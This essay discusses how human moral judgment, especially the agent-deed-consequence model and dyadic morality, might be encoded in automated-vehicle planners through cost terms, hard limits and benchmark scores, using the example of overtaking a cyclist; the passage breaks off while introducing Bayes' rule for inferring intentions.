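# Encoding Human Moral Judgment in Automated Vehicles: Several Moral Inputs and Differing Levels of Hazard

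## What an automated vehicle decides and where moral judgment could enter

An automated vehicle (AV) uses software to perform the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions, such as within one mapped city. Cars that steer or brake for a driver who must stay attentive are not AVs. Human drivers often settle small moral questions without much thought, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, whether to cross a painted line to do so, and how long to hold up the traffic behind. In an AV, the people who write and train the software settle these questions in advance for a whole fleet. Psychologists, philosophers and engineers have therefore begun to study how people judge driving, and whether a vehicle could use such judgments when it chooses its path.

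Driverless service is already ordinary in parts of the United States. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had reached 14 US cities by 2 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas followed on 15 September (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). New cities tend to open gradually. Waymo did not announce until 14 October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). At the end of that month, it expanded its existing service areas further (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

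Waymo is less advanced abroad. Popa noted that it had no permit for London in mid-September. In Germany, it was only about to start mapping and testing with drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Waymo (2026) expects to begin testing a Toyota fleet in Japan in 2027. Waymo is one of several operators, so its map understates how widely automated vehicles operate.

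### From sensors to steering

Engineers commonly divide the driving software into perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception uses sensor readings to work out which objects are around the vehicle, where they are and how fast they are moving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's cars combine cameras, which can read signs and traffic lights, with radar, which measures speed, and lidar, a laser scanner that captures shape and distance.

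Prediction estimates where each road user will go over the next few seconds, usually as a spread of possibilities. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a neural network that returns a most likely path with a bell-shaped margin of uncertainty around it. The planning software, or planner, then generates possible paths for the vehicle, compares them and picks one. Control converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle starts again a moment later.

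An error in one stage of the driving software affects the stages after it. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the collision, but it kept switching its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the later stages never produced a reasonable way to avoid the crash. Giving pedestrians special protection in the planner would have helped little, because the software had not recognised a pedestrian. Any moral input to the planner therefore depends on perception.

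The stages are less distinct in newer systems. Waymo has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, though it rejects using a single network to turn raw pixels into steering commands. It keeps a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Such a system still compares paths, even where no single block of code does so.

### Scoring the ways past a cyclist

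In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented 18 experts with the following situation. An AV is taking a passenger to an important meeting along a two-way road with a solid double yellow line, which prohibits crossing. A cyclist ahead is riding at half the AV's speed. No safe passing zone is in sight, but the oncoming lane is empty. A planner may generate a great many paths, but they roughly amount to staying behind the cyclist, squeezing past inside the lane, or crossing the line and passing wide.

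The classic way to choose is to give every path a cost and take the cheapest. The cost is a weighted sum:

cost(path) = w₁c₁(path) + w₂c₂(path) + …

Each c measures one feature of the path, and its weight w sets how much that feature counts. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) has terms of this kind for safety, comfort, traffic rules and completing the trip. Its penalty for passing too close grows with the vehicle's speed and with the square of the shortfall in clearance. If the target clearance is 1.5 m, a pass at 0.5 m falls short by twice as much as a pass at 1 m, so at the same speed its penalty is four times as large. *QuAD* (2024) adds penalties for driving over a solid lane line and for exceeding the speed limit, and a reward for distance travelled. Staying behind the cyclist therefore scores worse on progress, squeezing past scores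 worse on safety, and crossing the line scores worse on legality, so the planner's choice among them depends on the weights.

Researchers now often grade planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that takes short recorded drives and scores the path a planner proposes for each. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula for its first version:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable surface. TTC (time to collision) checks that no crash is imminent, EP measures progress along the route, and C measures comfort. A high score on one term inside the bracket can make up for a low score on another, but NC and DAC are multiplied terms, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that a zero on either makes the whole score zero, however quick and smooth the ride.

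That distinction matters a great deal in the cyclist example. Suppose progress is measured against the faster path, so staying behind the cyclist at half speed earns 0.5 for progress and full marks for everything else. The score is (5 + 2.5 + 2)/12, or 0.79. A clean pass across the yellow line scores higher, at 1, because the first version of the benchmark has no active term for driving on the wrong side.

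The second version multiplies the score by a term for driving in the oncoming lane. By default, according to *CodeWAM* (2026), this term drops to 0.5 when the vehicle covers 2 m of oncoming lane within a second, and to 0 at 6 m, which a car covers in a second at about 22 km/h. The pass now scores zero and the AV stays behind the bicycle, although the road is the same. However, a breach carries no penalty if the human driver in the recording committed it too, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). If that driver crossed the line, the AV may cross it without losing points.

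### Moral choices already in the numbers

Scoring an automated vehicle's driving involves ethical judgments, such as who is to blame for a crash, though few engineers would call this ethics. The NAVSIM collision term applies a rough theory of responsibility by covering only crashes that count as the vehicle's fault. *FlowR2A* (2026) lists these as front collisions, collisions with stopped objects, and side collisions while the vehicle straddles lanes or is off the drivable surface. Being hit from behind does not affect the vehicle's score.

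Moral judgment could also enter through the relative weights given to different wrongs. Wang and colleagues report that Bench2Drive, a benchmark in which simulated traffic reacts to the vehicle, multiplies the score by 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for running a red light or driving too slowly. Under one of its two protocols, the slowness penalty applies each time, so driving too slowly twice (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49) lowers the score slightly more than hitting one pedestrian. Presumably nobody believes it is morally worse. The factors exist to rank software, but a team that tunes its planner to rank higher also adopts their relative weights.

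How a vehicle passes a cyclist also affects who bears the risk. Passing wide lowers the danger to the cyclist but slightly raises it for the passenger and for anyone who appears in the oncoming lane. Squeezing past puts most of the risk on the cyclist, who has no bodywork for protection. Planners have long been able to distinguish between road users. *AutonoVi* (2017) used a separate constant for each type of road user in its cost for nearness, so somebody has to pick the constant for a bicycle, and *LookOut* (2021) computed collision costs separately for each class. In work that Chen and colleagues cite, the philosopher Patrick Lin argued that following distances and ways of steering round cyclists are moral choices about how much risk different people run. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) also shifts attention toward risk and away from thought experiments in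 which a vehicle must choose between two almost certainly fatal crashes.

### What an ethical setting would be

An ethical setting is a rule, limit or weight that someone puts in the planner for a moral reason. It could be a cost term, a hard limit or a learned reward, and the choice of form also has moral consequences.

A cost term is easy to add to a weighted sum. A designer could raise the penalty for passing close to a bicycle, or lower the penalty for crossing a solid line when the lane beyond is empty. A slight encroachment incurs a smaller penalty than a large one. The drawback is that other terms can outweigh any penalty. If the reward for progress is large enough, the planner will choose a pass that frightens the cyclist.

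Unlike a cost in the planner's calculation, a hard limit cannot be outweighed by gains elsewhere. Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, set a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking cyclists would exceed it, the planner must stay behind them, however much time overtaking would save. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self Driving Cars* proposes a similar limit based on duty. An AV may not violate the duty of care it owes to others, so it may not avoid a bicycle by swerving into a car whose driver was obeying the law. The weakness of hard limits is that they treat a small breach like a large one. A planner also needs an instruction for when every available path breaks a limit. Geisslinger and colleagues let their planner exceed the maximum risk in that case.

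Software with a learned reward adjusts itself to improve against scores or examples of good driving, so nobody writes the moral weight down directly. *FlowR2A* uses benchmark scores in this way. Waymo's Critic, a related AI system, reviews driving on the road and in simulation for safety, legality, smooth progress and comfort. Learning can pick up distinctions that no engineer thought to list, but it can also pick up the habits of whoever supplied the examples, which are harder to find in a trained network than in a table of weights.

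### Whose judgment, and of what kind

Moral philosophy offers three broad accounts of what such a setting should track. Virtue ethics judges conduct by the character it expresses, so the standard would be what a patient and considerate driver would do behind the cyclist. Deontology judges the act itself by duties and rules. The double yellow line forbids crossing, and an empty lane alone does not change that. Consequentialism judges by outcomes, so the delay would be weighed against the chance and severity of a crash. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent-deed-consequence (ADC) model, which draws on all three accounts and treats a moral judgment as a combination of evaluations of a person's character and intentions, the act, and its outcome. The planner scores above already contain rules and outcomes in some form, but character has no obvious place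 in them.

The ADC model is primarily descriptive, meaning that it concerns how people make moral judgments rather than the normative question of how people or machines ought to make them. The cyclist interviews show how easily the two can be confused. Suryana and colleagues found that experts who predicted that the AV would stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Only one expert, the sole specialist in AV law, said outright that it *should* stay behind, while several thought it should pass. These interviews describe the normative opinions of 18 people, most of them from three countries, and cannot establish that AVs ought to cross yellow lines. The experts did not even agree about the law, as one believed that British rules would permit the pass.

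What people judge to be right does not settle how AVs should behave without a further argument. Cecchini and colleagues argue from trust that people will accept AVs more readily if the vehicles behave as common-sense morality expects, and that designers should combine lay intuitions with the judgment of ethicists, engineers and other experts. This is a good reason to find out what people think but a weaker reason to copy them, since speeding does not become right because a population tolerates it.

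Even a designer who accepts the argument faces two difficulties. The first is that judgments draw on several inputs, which can conflict. A driver who speeds an injured passenger to hospital has a good motive but breaks a rule, and may or may not crash on the way. The second is that a single input can support opposite choices. In the case of the cyclist, some of the experts interviewed gave safety as the reason to stay back, and others gave it as the reason to pass and keep traffic moving. A planner has to make one choice, so somebody must decide how much each input counts or which one prevails.

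The other difficulty is that the balance may change with the hazard. Psychologists separate low-stakes situations, which pose no threat to life, from high-stakes ones, and most of their work on AVs concerns high stakes. Cecchini and colleagues review virtual-reality studies of deadly dilemmas, in which participants broadly favoured saving the larger number. In the team's own low-stakes scenes, the driver's character had the most consistent influence. The tasks differed too much to show that hazard caused the shift, but the contrast is a reason not to apply weights from one setting to the other.

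Geisslinger and colleagues built a change of this kind into their planner. Its cost function adds up risk, comfort and mobility while an acceptable path exists, but counts only risk when none does. The planner therefore has two modes, whereas passing the cyclist can involve many levels of hazard, from an empty oncoming lane to a lorry 400 metres away to the same lorry at 100 metres. People's judgments may not change at the point where the planner switches modes.

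## The agent-deed-consequence model and the case for using it

A designer who wants to set weights by human judgment first needs a theory of what people weigh. The ADC model is one such theory, although it was not originally developed for cars. Dubljević and Racine (2014) proposed it in *The ADC of moral judgment* to explain how people judge someone's conduct almost at once, without being able to trace how they reached their verdict. According to IRCM's *How do we make moral judgements?* (2014), a release from the Montréal institute where Dubljević then worked, the approach covers the simple, fast intuitions people regularly use.

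### Three quick evaluations

Working out how much blame or praise a person deserves is hard. Dubljević and Racine suggest that the mind replaces that question with three easier ones, a shortcut that psychologists call attribute substitution. It asks whether the person is decent, whether the action was right, and whether it turned out well. A separate process handles each question. The first compares the person with a role model, the second analyses the action, and the third tallies the consequences. Each produces a positive or negative valence, and the mind rapidly combines the valences into a single intuitive judgment. Because this happens unconsciously, people cannot report the weights they use, so researchers have to change the details of a story and compare the verdicts.

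Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, use the same evaluations to explain a long stalemate in philosophy. Virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism each appeal to people by building on one of the evaluations they already make, but each runs into trouble when it excludes the others. Most people confidently say that lying is wrong, yet they may reluctantly accept a lie to a serial killer who asks where his intended victims are. A theory based only on the deed cannot allow that exception. In the ADC model, the lie remains a negative deed, but the motive and the outcome count in its favour.

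### What the formulas settle

Dubljević and colleagues write a case as a row of valences and the overall moral judgment as MJ. The formula [A+][D-][C+] = [MJ+] describes a good person who does a normally wrong thing with good results, and whose conduct people accept overall. Three inputs with two valences each make eight possible cases. The table applies them to a driver overtaking a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line.

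| Inputs | Example | Verdict in Dubljević and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| [A+][D+][C+] | A considerate driver waits for a legal gap and everyone gets home safely | Positive |
| [A+][D+][C-] | A considerate driver waits for a legal gap, but the cyclist falls | Positive |
| [A+][D-][C+] | A considerate driver crosses the line to leave more room, and everyone gets home safely | Positive |
| [A-][D+][C+] | A hostile driver waits for a legal gap and everyone gets home safely | Positive |
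| [A+][D-][C-] | A considerate driver crosses the line to leave more room, but the cyclist falls | None given |
| [A-][D+][C-] | A hostile driver waits for a legal gap, but the cyclist falls | None given |
| [A-][D-][C+] | A hostile driver crosses the line, but everyone gets home safely | None given |
| [A-][D-][C-] | A hostile driver crosses the line and the cyclist falls | Negative |

The model's predictions are firm only when the inputs are all positive or all negative. When a single input is bad, the formulas give a positive verdict, but the surrounding text says only that people may be more likely to excuse a bad result or forgive a bad character. It leaves conflicts between the inputs to be settled by experiments.

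A little arithmetic shows what is missing. Count each input as +1 or -1, give each a positive weight w, and add them up. The all-positive case then comes out positive, and the all-negative case negative, whatever the weights are. The driver who crosses the line out of consideration comes out positive only if character and outcome together outweigh the deed:

w(A) + w(C) > w(D)

With equal weights, the score is 1 - 1 + 1 = 1, and the model works like a majority vote. If the deed counts three times as much as either other input, the score is 1 - 3 + 1 = -1, and the same driver is in the wrong. In this simple version, the formulas with one bad input can all be true only if no input outweighs the other two combined, which the notation does not guarantee.

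Experiments suggest that the formula often fails. In the 2018 study, people rated how acceptable someone's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10, and the regression coefficients put [A+][D-][C+] at about 4.0 in an everyday story and 8.3 in a life-threatening one. In the everyday story, a loyal husband lies to his wife about a medical scare that proves to be a false alarm. The version with every input negative comes to 2.1, so his loyalty and the happy ending raised the rating, but not past the middle of the scale. The workplace experiments in *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* give stronger evidence against the formula. When the deed was bad, neither a good agent nor good consequences appeared to affect the judgment.

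In 2020 Dubljević described the same combination in weaker terms, as a bad deed that good intentions and a good consequence would mitigate. This description fits the husband's case better than [MJ+] does. But mitigated conduct can still be wrong, and a planner needs a verdict on whether crossing a line would be wrong before it can decide whether to cross.

### The argument for putting the model in vehicles

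When the 2018 study appeared, NC State University (2018) quoted Dubljević as saying he was already working on the model as a basis for AI and self-driving cars. Dubljević (2020) made the full case two years later in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, which contrasted the model with the two designs that had dominated the debate. A "selfish" AV protects its passengers and property at all costs, and a utilitarian AV minimises the number of deaths. Neither design factors in what other people on the road are trying to do.

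His main example is a terror attack like the one in Nice in 2016, when a man drove a truck into a crowd and killed 86 people. Suppose five attackers in a truck are ramming pedestrians and driving head-on at AVs. An AV in their path can hit the truck or swerve into a pedestrian. The utilitarian vehicle hits the pedestrian because one death is fewer than five. The selfish vehicle also hits the pedestrian, because that would damage it less than hitting the truck. Attackers who knew how the AVs were programmed could use them as extra weapons.

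A fleet built on the ADC model would instead tag the truck as a bad agent after its first few seconds of ramming. Empty AVs would no longer break the law to swerve out of its way, and they might even form a roadblock. AVs with passengers would no longer favor the attackers over a single pedestrian because there are more attackers.

The example shows that counting the deaths in one collision is a bad way to choose, but not that a vehicle needs to judge character. The truck will go on killing if everyone makes way for it, so a utilitarian planner that looked a few minutes ahead would also try to stop it. That planner would use the attackers' intentions as evidence of future harm. To show that intention matters in its own right, Dubljević would need a case with the same expected harm either way. For example, one truck could have a murderous driver and another a driver who has fainted, with both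 equally likely to hit the same people. Most people would judge the drivers very differently, but it is much less clear that an AV should treat the trucks differently.

The two rival designs are also simpler than most real planners. Dubljević imagines a lorry that has broken down on a country road with a no-passing line, and argues that utilitarian AVs would queue behind it forever because no lives are at stake. That follows only if the vehicles are designed to consider nothing but lives. Engineers use cost functions that include progress, so a long enough wait would outweigh the penalty for crossing the line. His criticism applies better to a planner with an absolute ban on crossing.

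The model looks more useful in ordinary conflicts between a rule and the reason for breaking it. NC State University's *What Ethical Models for Autonomous Vehicles Don't Address*, a release about the 2020 paper, gives the example of running a red light to get out of the way of a speeding ambulance. A planner that records only the violation will score this badly, while one that records only the outcome may come to treat red lights as optional when the junction is clear. With separate inputs, the deed can still count as negative even when another input overrides it. Dubljević also sees the model as a platform for assessing what went wrong after a bad decision. This is an advantage because an investigator could check whether the vehicle misread the rule, misjudged the danger or gave one of them too much weight. But any planner with separate, readable terms offers the same help, so this advantage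 does not depend on these three inputs being the right ones.

### Agreement on inputs, disagreement on weights

People disagree about moral theory, both within and across countries, so a standard based on any one theory will look arbitrary to many of them. Dubljević's first answer is that countries also disagree about which side of the road to drive on, and traffic still works.

This is a weak analogy. Almost nobody believes that driving on the left is wrong, and any convention will do as long as everyone nearby follows it. A dispute about how much danger a cyclist should bear to save a passenger time is different, because a convention that everyone follows can still be unfair to cyclists. The analogy does show that AVs could follow different settings in different countries, as they already must with traffic law.

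His better answer is that people who argue about the foundations of ethics often agree about practice. He points to the shared principles of medical ethics and to Germany's ethics code for automated driving. He quotes an account of the German discussions, in which people disagreed considerably but still reached consensus on most practical questions. The ADC model might help people reach such agreement because it includes something important to each major theory.

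However, a deontologist and a consequentialist can agree that intentions, rules and outcomes all matter and still disagree about how to weigh them, such as whether a good outcome excuses a broken rule. A strict deontologist might object to the whole scheme, since it lets enough good in the other two inputs outweigh a violation.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who hold different moral theories judge differently. In ordinary traffic scenes, Cecchini and colleagues found no significant evidence that ethicists' preferred theories changed how they used the three inputs, which is about the best support Dubljević's answer has. The 2018 study did find a difference when lives were at stake. A good outcome raised the acceptability of the conduct by about 3.0 points for a respondent with average consequentialist leanings, and by about 3.9 for someone one standard deviation more consequentialist.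 Agreement may therefore be weakest in dangerous situations, where the setting matters most. None of these participants said whether they would accept a vehicle that used their judgments.

### From how people judge to how a vehicle should act

Even with complete agreement, a description of how people make moral judgments would not establish how vehicles should behave. Philosophers trace this objection to David Hume. Dubljević still calls the ADC model both descriptive and normative, and he defends the normative claim in two steps.

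He begins with a principle usually credited to Kant, that "ought implies can". Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so facts about human abilities bear on ethics. In his deliberately absurd example, someone claims that equality obliges men to give birth, and biology is enough to refute the claim. He accepts that the gap between "is" and "ought" is a useful warning, since people once treated women's lower pay as a natural fact and concluded that women should earn less. But he thinks using the warning against every argument that draws on evidence goes too far.

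He is right about that, but the principle is much weaker than he needs. "Ought implies can" only rules out duties that nobody could fulfil, without establishing which of the remaining options is right. People can judge by character, deed and consequence, by outcomes alone, or by a rule book, so the principle rules out none of these approaches.

The model also fits machines awkwardly, because their abilities differ from ours. According to Dubljević and Racine, people fall back on quick cues because blame and praise are hard to compute. A vehicle that can estimate the risk of a hundred paths in a moment needs some of those cues less. But it may be unable to tell a considerate driver from a hostile one. If so, the principle that "ought implies can" counts against giving it a duty to judge character.

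Second, Dubljević shifts the burden of proof to the model's critics. He argues that people judge as the model describes, that the model incorporates the intuitions behind the leading moral theories, and that it should therefore be presumed sound unless critics supply evidence that it is inadequate.

This is partly reasonable, since moral philosophers routinely treat widespread intuitions as evidence, and it would be strange if intention, rules and harm were all irrelevant. But the presumption covers only the choice of inputs. The three theories do not jointly support any particular set of weights, and where they conflict, the combined verdict will be wrong according to at least one of them. Popularity alone cannot justify the weights, as Dubljević's own example of unequal pay shows.

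There is also a practical reason to leave the burden of justifying a moral standard with whoever wants to install it in AVs. Cyclists and pedestrians do not choose the software in the cars that drive past them. Dubljević partly concedes this in NC State University's release, where he calls for more virtual reality studies and for vigorous testing in driving simulators before any supposedly ethical AVs regularly share the road with people.

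Another way to bridge the gap is to ask who sets the weights. Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI Clinical Decision Support Systems*, considers the ADC model a promising guide for medical software but purely descriptive. He argues that no description of human judgment can make a machine-assisted decision legitimate. Legitimacy, in his view, has to come from a fair and open procedure in which the people affected take part and someone is accountable for the result.

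For an AV, that would mean settling the weights in public, with cyclists and pedestrians represented, and using the psychology as evidence in the discussion. The transfer from medicine is imperfect, because Lozano wants software that supports a clinician's judgment, whereas all the deliberation about an AV would have to happen before it is on the road passing a bicycle. Even so, this kind of procedure seems a better basis for a normative claim than a presumption that critics have to rebut.

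### Dyadic morality and perceived harm

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, proposed a rival theory with fewer parts, in which people judge conduct by comparing it with a single template of an intentional agent who makes a victim suffer. They call the agent and victim a moral dyad. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, illustrate the theory with a made-up verb. Readers who are told that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried, automatically judge that he acted immorally. They do not know what he did, so they must be responding to the pattern of someone hurting someone vulnerable.

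In this theory, people perceive harm on a continuum, and their perceptions need not match any objective measure. Speeding, for example, falls between overspending and theft. Condemnation also depends on a broken norm and negative feeling. An adult who spits in their own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts everyone at the table, but the act lacks the force of a moral wrong because it has no victim. Once people think an act is wrong, they also tend to see harm in it, which is how Schein and Gray explain why people condemn apparently harmless acts.

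Suppose a driver crosses a solid line on a straight, empty road with a clear view for a kilometre. The ADC model counts the deed as negative, so it predicts that people will judge the driver somewhat less favourably than one who kept to the rules. In dyadic morality, the verdict depends on whether people picture a victim. If they perceive no danger to anyone, the driver has done little more than break a convention. An experiment could separate the theories by asking people how dangerous the manoeuvre seemed and looking only at the judgments of those who saw no danger. The test would be imperfect, because people who disapproved of the driver for another reason might report danger to match their disapproval.

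Dyadic morality would also suggest a different planner. The planner would have less need for a separate estimate of character, but it would have to predict how threatening a manoeuvre looks to people nearby, which is not the same as how dangerous it is. A computer that steers to the centimetre may be able to pass a cyclist quite safely at 80 cm, but the pass will still frighten the cyclist.

The theory has its own difficulty with driverless cars. An article in The Psychologist notes that car accidents cause harm without being immoral, and concludes that the template requires an agent whom people perceive as capable of intention. That agent may be a corporation, so when an AV hurts someone, people might see a mere accident, or they might treat the company that built the car as the agent. The ADC model has a similar difficulty, since it is unclear what should count as the agent.

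Dyadic morality is appealing mainly because it is simple, but critics usually object to that simplicity. In *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, Pizarro and Tannenbaum admire the attempt to explain so much with so little, but they doubt that the theory can account for several newer findings about moral judgment. Schein and Gray themselves concede that the early claims for the theory went beyond the evidence.

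### Could the model be shown false?

The opposite criticism of the ADC model is that it is flexible enough to fit anything. The most detailed regression in the 2018 study has eight coefficients: one for the baseline, three for the effects of the individual inputs, and four for how the inputs change one another's effects. An experiment with eight versions of a story produces eight averages, and eight free coefficients can reproduce any eight averages exactly. A close fit to the averages at that level of detail is therefore not evidence for the theory.

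The model makes predictions that can fail. Dubljević and colleagues predicted that acceptability would be higher with a good agent than with a bad one, and likewise for the deed and the consequence. These predictions held in their two stories, but the one about deeds failed in a traffic study. Ethicists who read the written scenes used by Cecchini and colleagues rated rule-breaking as more acceptable than rule-keeping, at 5.17 against 3.79 out of 10. The researchers suggested, among other things, that readers may have seen the violations as minor or justified. They still concluded that their two studies partly supported the model.

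That explanation may well be correct, but it shows how researchers can explain away a result that doesn't fit the model. If breaking a traffic rule doesn't lower acceptability, they can say the deed was never really negative, whereas if it does, they can count the finding as support. Measuring each valence separately, before anyone gives an overall verdict, would address this problem. The 2018 team did something like this in its pretests, asking people how bad the agent, deed or consequence was on its own and dropping two stories in which the contrast failed. However, only two of the original seven stories survived all the pretests, so the support comes from unusually clear cases, while the valence of many deeds in real traffic is disputed.

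Critics can at least make specific objections to a more exact model. The CNI model, for example, estimates people's sensitivity to consequences, their sensitivity to moral norms, and their general preference for inaction over action. *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) replies to critics who questioned the model's assumptions, its test dilemmas, and whether its findings held when its specification changed. The ADC formulas are too loose for that last kind of check because they do not specify how the inputs combine.

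Supporters of the ADC model could seriously test it by estimating the weights from one set of traffic scenes, publishing them, and then predicting people's ratings of scenes that nobody had yet judged. The weights could vary with the danger, but only according to a rule fixed in advance. If researchers had to estimate the weights afresh for every scene, the model would still be a handy vocabulary for describing moral judgments, but it would be of little use in a vehicle that regularly encounters situations nobody has rated.

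## Turning character, conduct and outcome into signals a vehicle can read

In experiments on moral judgment, researchers usually tell participants directly about a driver's character. *Morality on the road*, a study of written traffic scenes, illustrates the ADC model with an observant ambulance driver carrying a badly burned patient, a terrorist who rams pedestrians, and a drug dealer on a journey. An AV could recognise the ambulance from its lights and markings, and it could detect the ramming, but it could not pick out the drug dealer's car, which looks like any other.

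Driving software relies on sensor readings, maps and data from other vehicles, so each moral input needs a measurable proxy. *Moral Complexity in Traffic* (Cecchini and Dubljević, 2025) proposes driving style for the agent, compliance with traffic rules for the deed, and the distribution of risk for the consequence, with distinct ethical settings for each. Behind a cyclist, for example, a style setting might control how closely the AV follows, a rule setting whether it may touch the solid line, and a risk setting how much risk it may shift from the cyclist to its own passenger. A designer could then make the vehicle follow less closely without making it stricter about solid lines.

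Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, object that the ADC model often lacks the detail needed to say which attributes belong under each of its three components. They drew up their own list of 11 attributes and asked 100 people recruited on a campus to rate how relevant each was to various traffic scenes. Participants could also suggest attributes, and they added environmental harm and energy efficiency. The list is more concrete than the ADC headings, but it leaves out character. Gros and colleagues treat the car as the agent, and the only attributes they list under that heading are arriving on time and avoiding damage to the vehicle.

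### Rules and risks

Rule compliance is the easiest input to measure. An AV can compare its speed with the posted limit, its position with the lane markings, and its movements with the traffic lights. Cecchini and colleagues count keeping the rules as a good deed for an AV and breaking them as a bad one. That label is too coarse for a planner, since driving at 52 km/h and at 90 km/h in a 50 km/h zone would both count as bad deeds (D-). It is better to record the size of the breach first and assign the valence later.

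Some rules also need interpretation before software can score them. Whether an AV gave way at a junction depends on whether the other driver had to brake, and how hard, so an engineer has to choose a braking threshold. The readings can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe work in which small additions to a stop sign caused an image classifier to label it as a speed limit sign. A vehicle that made this error would run the stop sign and record its conduct as good.

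Outcomes are harder to encode because the planner has to choose before the outcome is known. It can only use risk, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose two drivers pass two cyclists at the same speed and distance, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fall, and one of the cyclists falls. People who know what happened would assign a bad outcome (C-) to one driver and a good outcome (C+) to the other, but a planner would have scored the two passes identically. Ratings of finished accidents therefore don't translate directly into weights on risk. Researchers would need to ask people to judge the pass before telling them how it ended.

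A single total would also hide who is in danger. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) measures risk to the AV separately from risk to everyone else. Its driving agents learn by trial and error, in either a selfish mode that minimises only the AV's own risk or an ethical mode that also counts other people's. With the main agent, EthicAR, the ethical mode produced the lowest risk to others overall, and the AV's own risk was about as low as in the selfish mode, or lower. That makes sense if most of the danger comes from collisions that hurt both sides, but the result gives little guidance for cases in which making one side safer leaves the other worse off.

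Another agent in the same work, LSTMSAC, however, occasionally left other road users at slightly greater risk in its ethical mode than in its selfish mode. Including other people's safety in the training does not guarantee that the resulting driving protects them, so developers have to measure that separately.

Crash risk also leaves out the fright of a close pass, which would come under psychological harm in Gros and colleagues' list. A planner could estimate fright roughly from clearance and closing speed, though engineers would have to calibrate the estimate against what riders report.

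### The character an AV's own driving appears to show

"Agent" can mean either the character of other road users, which an AV would have to infer, or the character that the AV's own driving appears to show. A designer who wants considerate AVs needs only the second, which doesn't require judging other drivers' motives.

Cecchini and colleagues accept that AVs are not moral agents in the human sense, but they argue that a vehicle's goals and driving style are analogous to intention and character. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* lists the aspects of driving style that occupants can perceive: speed, acceleration and braking, following distance, lane changes and overtaking, reactions to hazards, and how smooth or assertive the steering and speed control are. Researchers often contrast aggressive with defensive driving.

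Most of this is easy to compute from the vehicle's logs. An AV travelling 10 m behind a cyclist at 20 km/h is 1.8 seconds back. At 4 m it is 0.7 seconds back, and the cyclist will probably take it for an impatient driver. Asking passengers about a vehicle's style is not enough, because the ride is equally smooth at both distances and they may not notice the difference.

It is also possible to work backwards from driving to the priorities behind it. *Ethics2vec* (2025) compares 10 ways of controlling a vehicle's speed, from aggressive to careful. It treats the risk of an accident as a function of speed, and the risk of being late as a function of the time and the estimated journey remaining. The trade-off between them reveals an exchange rate:

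implied weight of an accident relative to lateness = reduction in risk of being late / increase in risk of an accident

Suppose a vehicle will speed up, adding 0.1 percentage points of accident risk, only if this cuts the risk of lateness by at least 1 point. It then treats an accident as 10 times as bad as being late. A more careful vehicle that requires a cut of at least 20 points treats an accident as 200 times as bad. If the risk estimates are reliable, an outside auditor could use these ratios to check a company's claim that its vehicles are considerate.

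But driving style overlaps with the other inputs. Following distance reflects patience, but it also affects the chance of a crash, and the law may regulate it. If a planner has one penalty for aggressive style and another for risk, and both rise as the gap shrinks, it counts the same short gap twice. The designer may want this, but the weight on risk then no longer shows how much risk counts. One solution is to limit the style term to behaviour that the rule and risk terms don't cover, such as edging forward at a crossing in a way that hurries people along.

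Gibea and Uszkai (2026) offer a more ambitious idea of good character in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*. Phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. They tentatively define it, for driving, as an ability to make decisions that fit the context and draw on experience, especially when drivers have to coordinate. Their examples include flashing the headlights to let someone merge and using the hazard lights to say thank you. They want AVs to have a functional version of this ability, and think that imitating human drivers alone would not provide the ethical framework this requires.

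This describes a good driver better than a scale from aggressive to defensive does, because a very defensive AV that never takes a gap holds up everyone behind it. Good judgment is hard to measure, however. Engineers could count how often other drivers brake because of the AV, or measure how long it holds up a queue, but these are at best indirect evidence, and a vehicle could score well on both by luck or by driving on quiet roads.

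### Inferring what other people intend

Planners already infer intentions of a limited kind. They need to know whether a car will pull out, which is a question about its next manoeuvre, not about why its driver wants to go there. The reasoning can be written as Bayes' rule, in its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

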